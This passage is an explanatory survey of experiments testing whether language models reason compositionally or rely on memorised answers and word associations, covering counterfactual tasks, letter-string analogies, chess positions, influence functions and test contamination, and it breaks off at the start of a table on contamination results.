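# Do Language Models Reason, or Retrieve and Associate? The Experimental Evidence

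## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models and answer many questions correctly, but researchers disagree about whether correct answers are evidence of reasoning. The model may have stored the answer during training, learned a statistical link between words in the question and words in the answer, or worked the answer out from separate pieces of knowledge. The output looks the same in each case, so experimenters have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

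The difference between reasoning and retrieval matters most when the training text doesn't contain the answer, because a general procedure might still work. It also matters for oversight, because people who read a model's output will miss some of its reasoning if it can combine facts without writing out the steps.

### Three routes to one answer

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model could reach the answer, Yoko Ono, in at least three ways.

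The training text may have contained this exact question with its answer, perhaps on a quiz page, and the model reproduces it. Or the model may rely on which words often appear together. Ono co-produced the song and was credited as its co-writer in 2017, so her name appears near the title in many texts that have nothing to do with her marriage. A model that gives the woman's name most often found near "Imagine" will be right. The third possibility is that the model looks up the song's performer, John Lennon, and then looks up his spouse. Researchers call each such lookup a hop, which makes this a two-hop question, and they call the unstated middle item (Lennon) the bridge entity.

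*Retrieval* means producing an answer that the model stored more or less whole during training. *Association* means producing an answer because it often appeared with features of the question in training, without the steps that would justify it. *Compositional reasoning* means reaching an answer by combining separately known facts or operations, where the intermediate result causes the final one.

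What makes the terms useful is that they predict different things when someone tampers with the question or with the facts behind it.

| | New wording, same meaning | A changed rule or detail makes the familiar answer wrong | An intermediate fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | May fail if the new wording is far from the stored one | The familiar answer persists | The familiar answer persists |
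| Association | Holds while the cue words remain | Whatever usually goes with the cues, often the familiar answer | The familiar answer persists, since the cues are the same |
| Compositional reasoning | Holds | The answer adapts | The answer follows the change |

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the first two of these tests to school mathematics by rewording a problem or changing one of its numbers. Arithmetic can also illustrate a change of rule. 35 + 47 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, where digits carry at nine instead of ten. The carrying procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has the procedure should answer 83, while one that relies on familiar sums will tend to answer 82. For the third column, suppose the network is altered so that its stored performer of "Imagine" is Stevie Wonder. If the model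 finds the performer's spouse by first identifying the performer, it should now answer with Wonder's spouse.

Real cases are less clear than the pure ones in the table. A stored answer can survive rewording if the training text contained the question in many wordings. A model that does reason can still fail after a change because it lacks the next fact it needs. Retrieval and association are also hard to tell apart using two of the table's three columns. Removing or changing part of the question helps distinguish them. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono" when the words about a spouse are gone, or when "mother" replaces "spouse", it was probably responding to the title alone.

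Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish three similar categories, which they call memorization, comprehension and reasoning, but they define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results of earlier steps. Two lookups in a fixed order would not qualify. Counting them as reasoning is a choice of definition, and it is convenient for experiments because two lookups are the smallest case in which one result has to feed into another.

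On either definition, reasoning can involve retrieval. The route through Lennon consists of two retrievals, and a model that had stored neither fact could not take it. "Does the model retrieve or reason?" therefore has no clear answer, but two narrower questions can be tested: whether the intermediate result causes the final answer, and whether the same procedure works on material where the familiar answer is wrong or missing. Even these may get a mixed answer for a single question put to the model, because a network can use a stored association and a two-step route at the same time.

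### The parts of a language model

Text enters a model as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. In its layers, *attention* moves information between token positions, and *feed-forward blocks* (also called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) process information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In the example, attention can bring information about "Imagine" to the end of the question, where the answer has to appear.

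Many facts appear to sit in the feed-forward blocks. A common way to picture such a block is as a memory of keys and values, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes, in essence, as

y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The vector at one token position is x. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, and x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches that key. The function σ converts the match into a strength, and the neuron adds its value vᵢ, scaled by that strength, to the output. Put crudely, a key that matches "performer of Imagine" would have a value that pushes the output towards "John Lennon", although a real fact may be spread over many neurons. The literature review in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats work on locating and editing facts as strong evidence that feed-forward blocks are a main site of factual storage. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization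 scaling laws in transformers*, describe a matching division of labour in small models that memorise random sequences, in which attention supplies information about which sequence is present and the feed-forward blocks hold the memory.

A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces one output token. The number and order of the layers are fixed, so a model that must answer the "Imagine" question immediately has to identify Lennon early enough for later layers to use that result. Researchers call this *latent reasoning* because the intermediate step doesn't appear in the text.

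A *chain of thought* removes that constraint. The model first writes something like "the performer is John Lennon", and those words become part of the input for every later forward pass. The second lookup can then start from the written name. The model also runs one forward pass for each token it writes, so it can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens.

All of this depends on the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. Training sets them in stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers, describes the usual sequence. In *pretraining*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model's task is to predict the next token, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage. *Fine-tuning* is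 further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It is also the usual way to teach a model new facts in an experiment. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own outputs, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train models that write long chains of thought before answering.

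### Spurious success and spurious failure

Two kinds of error run through this research, and Balesni and colleagues have names for both.

A *spurious success* is a right answer that looks like the result of reasoning but was produced another way. The simplest cause is memorisation of the test question. Subtler cases involve a *shortcut*, a cue that lets the model get the right answer without the step the test was meant to require. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to work out that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often occur together, and a model can answer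 from her name alone without finding the year. It can also ignore her name and guess "United States", because that is a frequent answer to questions that ask for a country.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Opening the Black Box*, include shortcuts that do not involve facts, such as treating an arithmetic operation as if the order of its terms did not matter. Such a habit can go unnoticed while every problem follows the same template. Extensive practice can also make it harder to tell whether a model is reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues ask the reader to compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind with one that has seen ten thousand. The next problem is new to both, but the second model may be able to complete a familiar pattern where the first would have to work something out.

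*Spurious failure* is the opposite error, in which the model has an ability that the experiment does not bring out. This usually happens because the set-up differs from the conditions in which models normally learn. To rule out memorised answers, experimenters often invent people and places and teach the model facts about them by fine-tuning. The model learns these facts late, in small numbers and in a narrow format, whereas it learned about Lennon and Ono from many contexts during pretraining. If it cannot combine the invented facts, the cause may be how it learned them.

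A model may also fail for more ordinary reasons. It may lack one of the facts it has to combine, it may misinterpret the instructions, or the altered task may be harder than the original.

Fixing one error tends to introduce the other. When a test uses real facts that a model learned in the normal way, the model may have picked up shortcuts to the answers from anywhere on the internet. Using invented facts removes those shortcuts, but also the normal way of learning. A single result from either design is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between designs that fail in different ways.

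### Four kinds of test

**Altered tasks.** The experimenter takes a task models do well and changes one rule, as in the base-9 sum. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call the result a counterfactual task. They treat a task as a function of an input and a set of background conditions, and they vary the conditions while keeping the reasoning procedure the same. Similar scores on both versions would suggest that the model uses a procedure that transfers, while a drop would suggest that it relies on habits tied to the familiar version. For that inference to hold, the versions must be about equally hard and the model must have understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues check understanding with a much easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. Even then, a drop does not show whether the familiar answer came from retrieval or association, and a good score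 does not prove that the variant was new to the model, since people do write about base 9.

**Data tracing** looks for evidence in the training text. If the corpus is open, researchers can search it for the test question itself, for overlapping strings of words, or for documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Most developers keep their training data closed, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion public documents instead and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a more indirect method for closed models, which is to hide one option of a published multiple-choice question and see whether the model can fill it in. Tracing can show that a model had the opportunity to memorise an answer, but not, by itself, that it did so. And when a search of a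 substitute corpus finds nothing, the real training data may still contain a match.

**Fact combination.** The model answers two single-hop questions separately and then a two-hop question that joins them, with no room to write intermediate steps. The single-hop questions check whether it knows the necessary facts. Among the two-hop questions for which it does, the share it gets wrong is called the compositionality gap. A variant of the test changes a fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the example of the footballer Lionel Messi: if an edit to the network gives him a new team, his league and country of residence may have to change too. *MQuAKE* (2023) supplies multi-hop questions whose correct answers depend on such edits. If the test rules out shortcuts, success is strong evidence that the model combined the facts. Failure is harder to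 interpret, particularly after an edit, because the editing method may have changed how the model completes one sentence without changing the underlying knowledge. Trivia questions about singers and footballers also cover only a small part of what people mean by reasoning.

**Internal inspection.** This test looks for the route inside the network, while the other three infer it from the answers or the training text. For a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) checks separately whether the network internally identifies Stevie Wonder and whether it then uses what it has stored about him. The second check matters because a network can represent a name without using it to produce the answer.

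The most direct way to test whether an internal state causes a model's answer is to change that state and see whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues consider the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", whose answer is Austin. The experimenter replaces the internal activity that represents Texas with the activity that represents California. If the answer depends on this intermediate state, it should change to Sacramento. If the model had merely stored "Austin" as the ending of that sentence, the swap should make little difference. The weakness of this kind of test is its limited coverage. Lindsey and colleagues trace the steps through a simplified copy of the network that reproduces the original imperfectly, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that a mechanism exists in certain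 contexts, but these cases don't establish how often a model relies on it.

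## Changing the rules of familiar tasks

Experimenters can change a task's rules without access to a model's weights or training data, so they can test commercial systems whose developers publish neither. In most results since 2023, scores fall when the rules change, but researchers disagree about why.

### The same function in a different world

In symbols, Wu and colleagues write a task as

f_w : X → Y

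where f turns an input x into an output y, and w, the "world", stands for the background conditions. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. An ordinary test varies x, and a counterfactual task varies w.

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7 + 2 is nine, which is written as 0 with 1 to carry. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, which gives another 0 and another carry, so the answer is 100. As a check, 27 and 62 in base 9 are 25 and 56 in base 10, and their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9.

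Wu and colleagues gave eleven tasks to four models from early 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The table shows GPT-4's scores in per cent when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", except in the program-writing task, where the prompt left it out. The last column gives its score on a check that it understood the new rule. For example, in the check for the altered chess game, GPT-4 had to give the starting positions of the knights and bishops.

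| Task | Usual world | Changed world | Usual score | Changed score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Python, which numbers list items from 0 | An invented twin of Python that numbers them from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing programs | As above | As above | 82.5 | 40.5 | Same check |
| Finding a sentence's subject and main verb | English word order | Five other word orders | 76 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
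| Logical deduction | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that violate it | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects on a map | Normal compass directions | Swapped, rotated or scrambled directions | 98 | 9–71 | 100 |
| Drawing objects with code | Upright | Flipped or rotated | 86 | 47–52 | 87–99 |
| Guitar chord fingering | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
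| Naming a note in a famous melody | C major | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Standard rules | One rule reversed | 100 | 61 | 96 |

GPT-4 lost about 60 points on addition and 49 on predicting a program's output. It passed most of the checks, so misreading the new rule can explain only a small part of those losses. Misreading may explain more of the weaker models' losses, since GPT-3.5 passed the check on the invented programming language only 26% of the time.

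Many of the changed-world scores were still well above chance. In SET, the model saw two cards and had to pick the third from the ten others on the board. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time, and GPT-4 managed 61%. Chess is the exception, because half the openings were legal and 53.6% is therefore close to chance. The small drop in logical deduction may also make the model look more capable than it is. The altered problems replaced words, such as "dogs" with "headphones", and Wu and colleagues point out that a model could reverse the replacement and solve the original problem, perhaps partly from memory.

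### Familiarity or difficulty

The example 27 + 62 is slightly unfair because it needs no carrying in base 10 and two carries in base 9. Wu and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee equal difficulty, and that base-9 sums also have more digits on average. But if difficulty were the main cause of the errors, base 16 should have been among the worst, since it adds six digits to the usual ten. GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16, against 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9, probably because programmers often use base 16 and people rarely use the other two.

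Other results show the same pattern. Among the altered compasses, GPT-4 did best with the one that swapped north and south, just as some plotting software runs its vertical axis downwards. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best with drop-D, which many guitarists use. Frequency in the training text explains these cases better than difficulty does.

So GPT-4's scores depended partly on familiar cases. It added four-digit numbers in base 10 with 83% accuracy, but there are about 81 million pairs of such numbers, and the training text very likely contained only a small share of them as worked sums. GPT-4 therefore more likely learned a way of adding that worked mainly in base 10 than stored the answers. Such a method is more general than retrieval but less general than the procedure taught in schools.

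The drop doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a general procedure either. When Wu and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, accuracy in base 8 rose from 60% to 97%. Sixteen examples raised accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so it must already have had most of what it needed for base-9 addition but failed to use it when the prompt only named the base. In base 11, though, a single example cut accuracy from 57% to 26% before further examples raised it to 87%. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum, partly because models that did well under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too.

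They conjectured, without testing people, that people might also do worse on the changed versions under time pressure but would succeed given enough time. A dispute over a different set of puzzles produced some data on this.

### The dispute over a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they see the rule as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles like this one in 1985 as a miniature setting for studying how people draw analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

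Because the alphabet is so familiar, the critics tested language models on altered versions of it. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used an invented alphabet and also widened the step from one letter to two, and GPT-3 did poorly on both changes. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the shuffling more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of non-letter symbols. Each prompt printed the new alphabet in full. In one alphabet, b and u trade places, so t comes just before b. If a u c d changes to a u c e in this alphabet, then q r s t should change to q r s b. A solver who falls back on the usual alphabet will write q r s u.

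Across all the alphabets, people answered 75% of the puzzles correctly, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well however many letters had moved, but the models did worse as more letters moved. As a comprehension check, Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and it was right at least 99% of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accept that the scores fell but explain the drop differently. They argue that the puzzles require a model to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are bad at counting. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code to look up the positions of letters and worked out the analogy itself, and its accuracy was statistically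 indistinguishable from people's. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. The results were almost the same with a second shuffled alphabet, created for the study, so the model had probably not memorised published test items.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve such analogies in an alphabet it had never seen, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. Plain GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, whereas the version with code could write out its reasoning and usually did so at length, so the two differed in more than access to code. Trouble with counting also seems a poor explanation for errors on the puzzles with a step of one letter, since GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly when asked.

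One detail does support Webb and colleagues. The version with code solved only one of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a step of two, and that was the only one in which it used code to measure the step. "Human-level" was also a modest standard here, since the version with code still missed 50 of its 120 puzzles.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), a later paper by the critics, suggests that counting may not be the whole explanation. It used number grids in which the solver has to find the pattern and fill in a blank. Webb and colleagues had always put the blank in the bottom right corner. When it could appear anywhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine cases. Perhaps it did better with the blank at the end because filling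 it in then amounts to continuing a text, which is what language models are trained to do. GPT-4 still scored 79% when arbitrary symbols replaced the digits, so it could handle unfamiliar contents in a familiar layout.

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions when the puzzles are hard, though shuffling the alphabet barely lowered their accuracy on the simplest ones. Webb and colleagues found that a step of two letters lowered people's accuracy as well as GPT-4's. When Lewis and Mitchell added one complication, such as reversing the target string, people solved only 36% of the puzzles across all alphabets and GPT-4 solved 27%. People's accuracy on these puzzles also dropped substantially when symbols replaced the letters. People are thus more robust than the models on easy puzzles, but the difference shrinks as the puzzles get harder, partly because both do badly. *Can large language models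 generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports a sharper contrast on other material, where children and adults easily carried analogies over to unfamiliar domains but the language models did not.

The evidence supports a narrower version of each side's main claim. GPT-4 was less robust than people in matched conditions, as Lewis and Mitchell said. It could also draw analogies without relying on the ordinary alphabet, as Webb and colleagues said, but only when it had code and room to write. Neither side tested models trained specifically to reason.

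### Changing the details and keeping the rules

A milder test keeps the rules and changes the details of a problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, is the best-known early example. It took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks, which were then filled in 50 times to make 50 sets of problems. A model that had learned the method for solving the problems should have scored about the same on every set, but scores varied between sets and tended to fall when the numbers changed.

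Adding a single irrelevant remark reduced accuracy far more, by up to 65%. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five, apparently because numbers in school problems usually enter the calculation. This error looks like association in the sense used here. The results describe models from 2024, and contamination of the original problems, which the next section discusses, may account for part of the difference between versions.

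*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) went further and controlled what the model had practised. It used "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "Exactly one of us is a knave", the same kind of reasoning makes Bob the knight and Ann the knave. Changing one sentence reverses the answer, so a model that recalls the old solution will get both people wrong.

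Their memorisation score combines two quantities:

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. The memorisation score is accuracy multiplied by one minus consistency, so a model that solves 90% of the originals and still solves 60% of those after the change scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Multiplying by accuracy prevents a model that can't solve any of the puzzles from counting as a heavy memoriser.

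After fine-tuning on a set of puzzles, models solved nearly all of them but often failed on slightly altered copies, which gave them high memorisation scores. The same training also made them better at puzzles they had not seen, including puzzles with a different number of islanders, and this improvement grew along with memorisation. The models became better reasoners even though they relied heavily on memory for the training puzzles, so evidence of memorisation in the other tests in this section is not necessarily evidence against reasoning.

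### Chess positions that nobody plays

Chess offers a way to grade how familiar a problem is without seeing the training data. Millions of recorded games show which positions people write about, and the rules stay the same however odd the board looks. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, first released in January 2026 and later extended, compared three sets of 500 positions:

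- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They are nearly all from well-known openings.
- Nearby positions came from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal start. None was in the database, but the boards still resemble early play.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares. Most could hardly arise in a real game.

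Each model had to recommend one move. A chess program then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000, which was also the score for an illegal move. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, so Pleiss and colleagues could run the same model with minimal and moderate reasoning. These figures come from the moves it gave in coordinate notation, such as e2e4.

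| GPT-5 | Familiar | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Illegal moves, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 |

With minimal reasoning, the model's play depended heavily on how familiar the board was. On the random boards, even the legal moves that GPT-5 and its predecessors chose were no better than legal moves picked at random. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 declined in the same way at their lowest reasoning settings.

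Pleiss and colleagues rely most on the illegal moves. They argue that an unfamiliar board may make it harder to find a good move, but that checking whether a move is legal takes the same fixed procedure on any board. Their supplementary data weaken this argument. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check must respond to the threat to the king, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not, so most of its remaining illegal moves came from failing to notice or answer a check. The problem was broader for models without much reasoning. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% on nearby boards to 52% on random ones.

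The paper also argues that written reasoning mainly amplifies memory. Its evidence is that reasoning helped proportionally less on random boards, even though GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each of them and 3,400 on each familiar one. In the main analysis, the average loss with minimal reasoning was 16 times as high on random boards as on familiar ones, and with moderate reasoning it was 25 times as high. But the ratio grew partly because the loss on familiar boards had nearly reached zero. The difference in average loss between the two kinds of board shrank from 782 to 278 in the table. If the model only retrieved known positions, reasoning would be unlikely to raise its share of legal moves from 35% to 88% on boards that almost certainly appear nowhere in its training data.

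The study did not test humans on the same boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts spotted checks with an error rate under 1%, even in an unfamiliar notation, but that task was much simpler.

### Newer models and unfamiliar tasks

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, have changed the results most on tasks designed to be new. The main example is the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive environments that the solver has to figure out by acting in them. Frontier models scored below 1% when it came out in 2026, a result Pleiss and colleagues cite to support their doubts about generalisation.

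Those doubts quickly became outdated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings, which it says are closer to real use and not aimed at the benchmark. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity.

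Stored answers cannot plausibly explain a result like this if the environments are new to the model. Practice on similar puzzles might explain part of it, since developers can train models on many invented environments, and the amount of such training can't be determined from a benchmark score. A new mathematical proof is cleaner evidence because no document could have contained it beforehand. According to OpenAI, Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

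A model that can solve new problems may still fall back on a familiar answer when one is available. Altered tasks test for this, unlike ARC-AGI puzzles, which have no familiar answer to compete with the right one. *The Table Says Otherwise* (June 2026) applies the idea to databases. It asks a model a question about a set of tables, then changes the facts in the tables and asks the identical question again. The wording and the steps needed to answer stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the changed facts.

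GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, lost no accuracy when the facts changed if the answer was in a single cell. It lost 10 points on questions at the next level of difficulty, which require joining information from different tables, and 19 points on those that needed the longest reasoning. Stronger models did better on the long-reasoning questions but still lost accuracy. The single-cell result shows that GPT-5.4-Mini could follow a table that contradicted what it had learned, but it did so less reliably when it also had to carry results from one step to the next.

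Some recent results that look similar measure something else. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B scored less than half on counterfactual questions about computer code, though they were nearly perfect on related questions. The questions are counterfactual in the causal sense, meaning that the model has to observe what happened, infer the hidden conditions behind it, and work out what would have happened if one thing had been different. The related questions are easier because they don't require inferring hidden conditions. The gap shows that the models were weak at this inference in late 2025, but it doesn't show whether they were relying on familiar cases.

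## Tracing answers back to training documents

Altered tasks test how a model performs on unfamiliar material. To find out what it learned from, researchers can ask which training documents an answer depends on. If a model retrieves the answer to 7 × 3, the answer should depend on documents that state it. If the model has learned to multiply, the answer should depend on documents that show multiplication with many different numbers, and many of the same documents should matter for 8 × 6.

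### Estimating a document's influence

To measure how a document affects a model's answers, researchers could remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. An *influence function* instead uses the trained model to estimate, without retraining, how the probability of an answer would change if one document had carried slightly more weight in training. The method comes from 1970s statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to language models with at least 810 million parameters.

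For a question q, an answer a and a training document d, the influence is

I(d) = −∇log p(a | q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

- p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to the answer.
- L(d) is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts the document's text badly.
- ∇, the gradient, lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the network's weights increases. The raised T means that the list is laid out as a row, so that multiplying it by the rest of the formula gives a single number.
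- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's pull on the weights into an estimate of how far they would move, which is less where the loss curves steeply.

Suppose a network has a single weight, and increasing it raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 2 and lowers the loss on the document at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 6, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely, and a negative score means the opposite.

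For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, so nobody can compute it directly. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent. They included only the weights in the feed-forward blocks, compressed the gradients for the questions and scored only a sample of the training documents.

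The researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions that require skills such as subtraction and counting, then removed the 2,000 most influential examples and fine-tuned the original model again. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. The influence scores therefore identify examples that matter in fine-tuning. Repeating the check on pretraining data would have required too much computation.

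### Trivia questions and slopes

Ruis and colleagues studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they scored how much the same 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, influenced its responses to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A typical factual question was about the name and height of the tallest mountain. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations. The models wrote out their working, and the influence scores covered both the working and the answer.

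The researchers then looked for each answer in the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. For the 7B model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. In those mathematical cases, they had to piece the answer together from separate documents. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero.

The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the 35B model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics that computes a slope. One was a JavaScript function containing the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), which works for any two points. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often near the top of the rankings as chance would predict.

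A document that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. Questions from the same mathematical task showed clear positive correlations in three of the four combinations of model and task, while most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. The similar wording of the mathematical questions could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the analysis with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Those mostly showed no correlation, although some of the original correlation seemed to come from the way the models formatted their steps.

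If the models had stored each answer separately, a different set of documents should have influenced the answer for each pair of points. We would expect shared influence if the models had learned one procedure from many documents. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers, relative to the information in those answers, which suggests that the models drew on a broader set of sources.

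The missing answers are weaker evidence than the shared influence, because an answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample of 5 million documents. In a partial search of the sample, Ruis and colleagues found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, though they found individual steps for 13. They found only three steps for slopes and equations. The correlations in influence don't depend on whether the sample contained the answers.

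The models might also have retrieved answers from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, since it would be strange for a model to need rare documents to learn how to subtract small numbers. They did not study the fine-tuning stage, and they tested only mathematics on which the models were at least 80% accurate. Their results show that models of this size can use learned procedures for easy problems, but Ruis and colleagues say that models may still retrieve answers in other cases.

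*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) partly fills the gap on fine-tuning by applying influence functions to fine-tuning examples. It reports that difficult code and mathematics problems both help with mathematical reasoning. Code therefore seems to matter for mathematics in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

A more basic doubt is whether influence functions find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by training small models twice, once on a full corpus and once with the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern removed. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, its influence scores should be high for the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues note that earlier work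 on language models, including that of Ruis and colleagues, had not checked this.

A high score therefore can't show that a model learned an answer from a particular document. The contrast between facts and mathematics is harder to dismiss, because the same method found the answers to many factual questions. Errors in the method could produce that contrast on their own only if it missed stored answers much more often in mathematics.

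### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call a test *contaminated* when its questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, and letting them continue.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
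|---|---|---|
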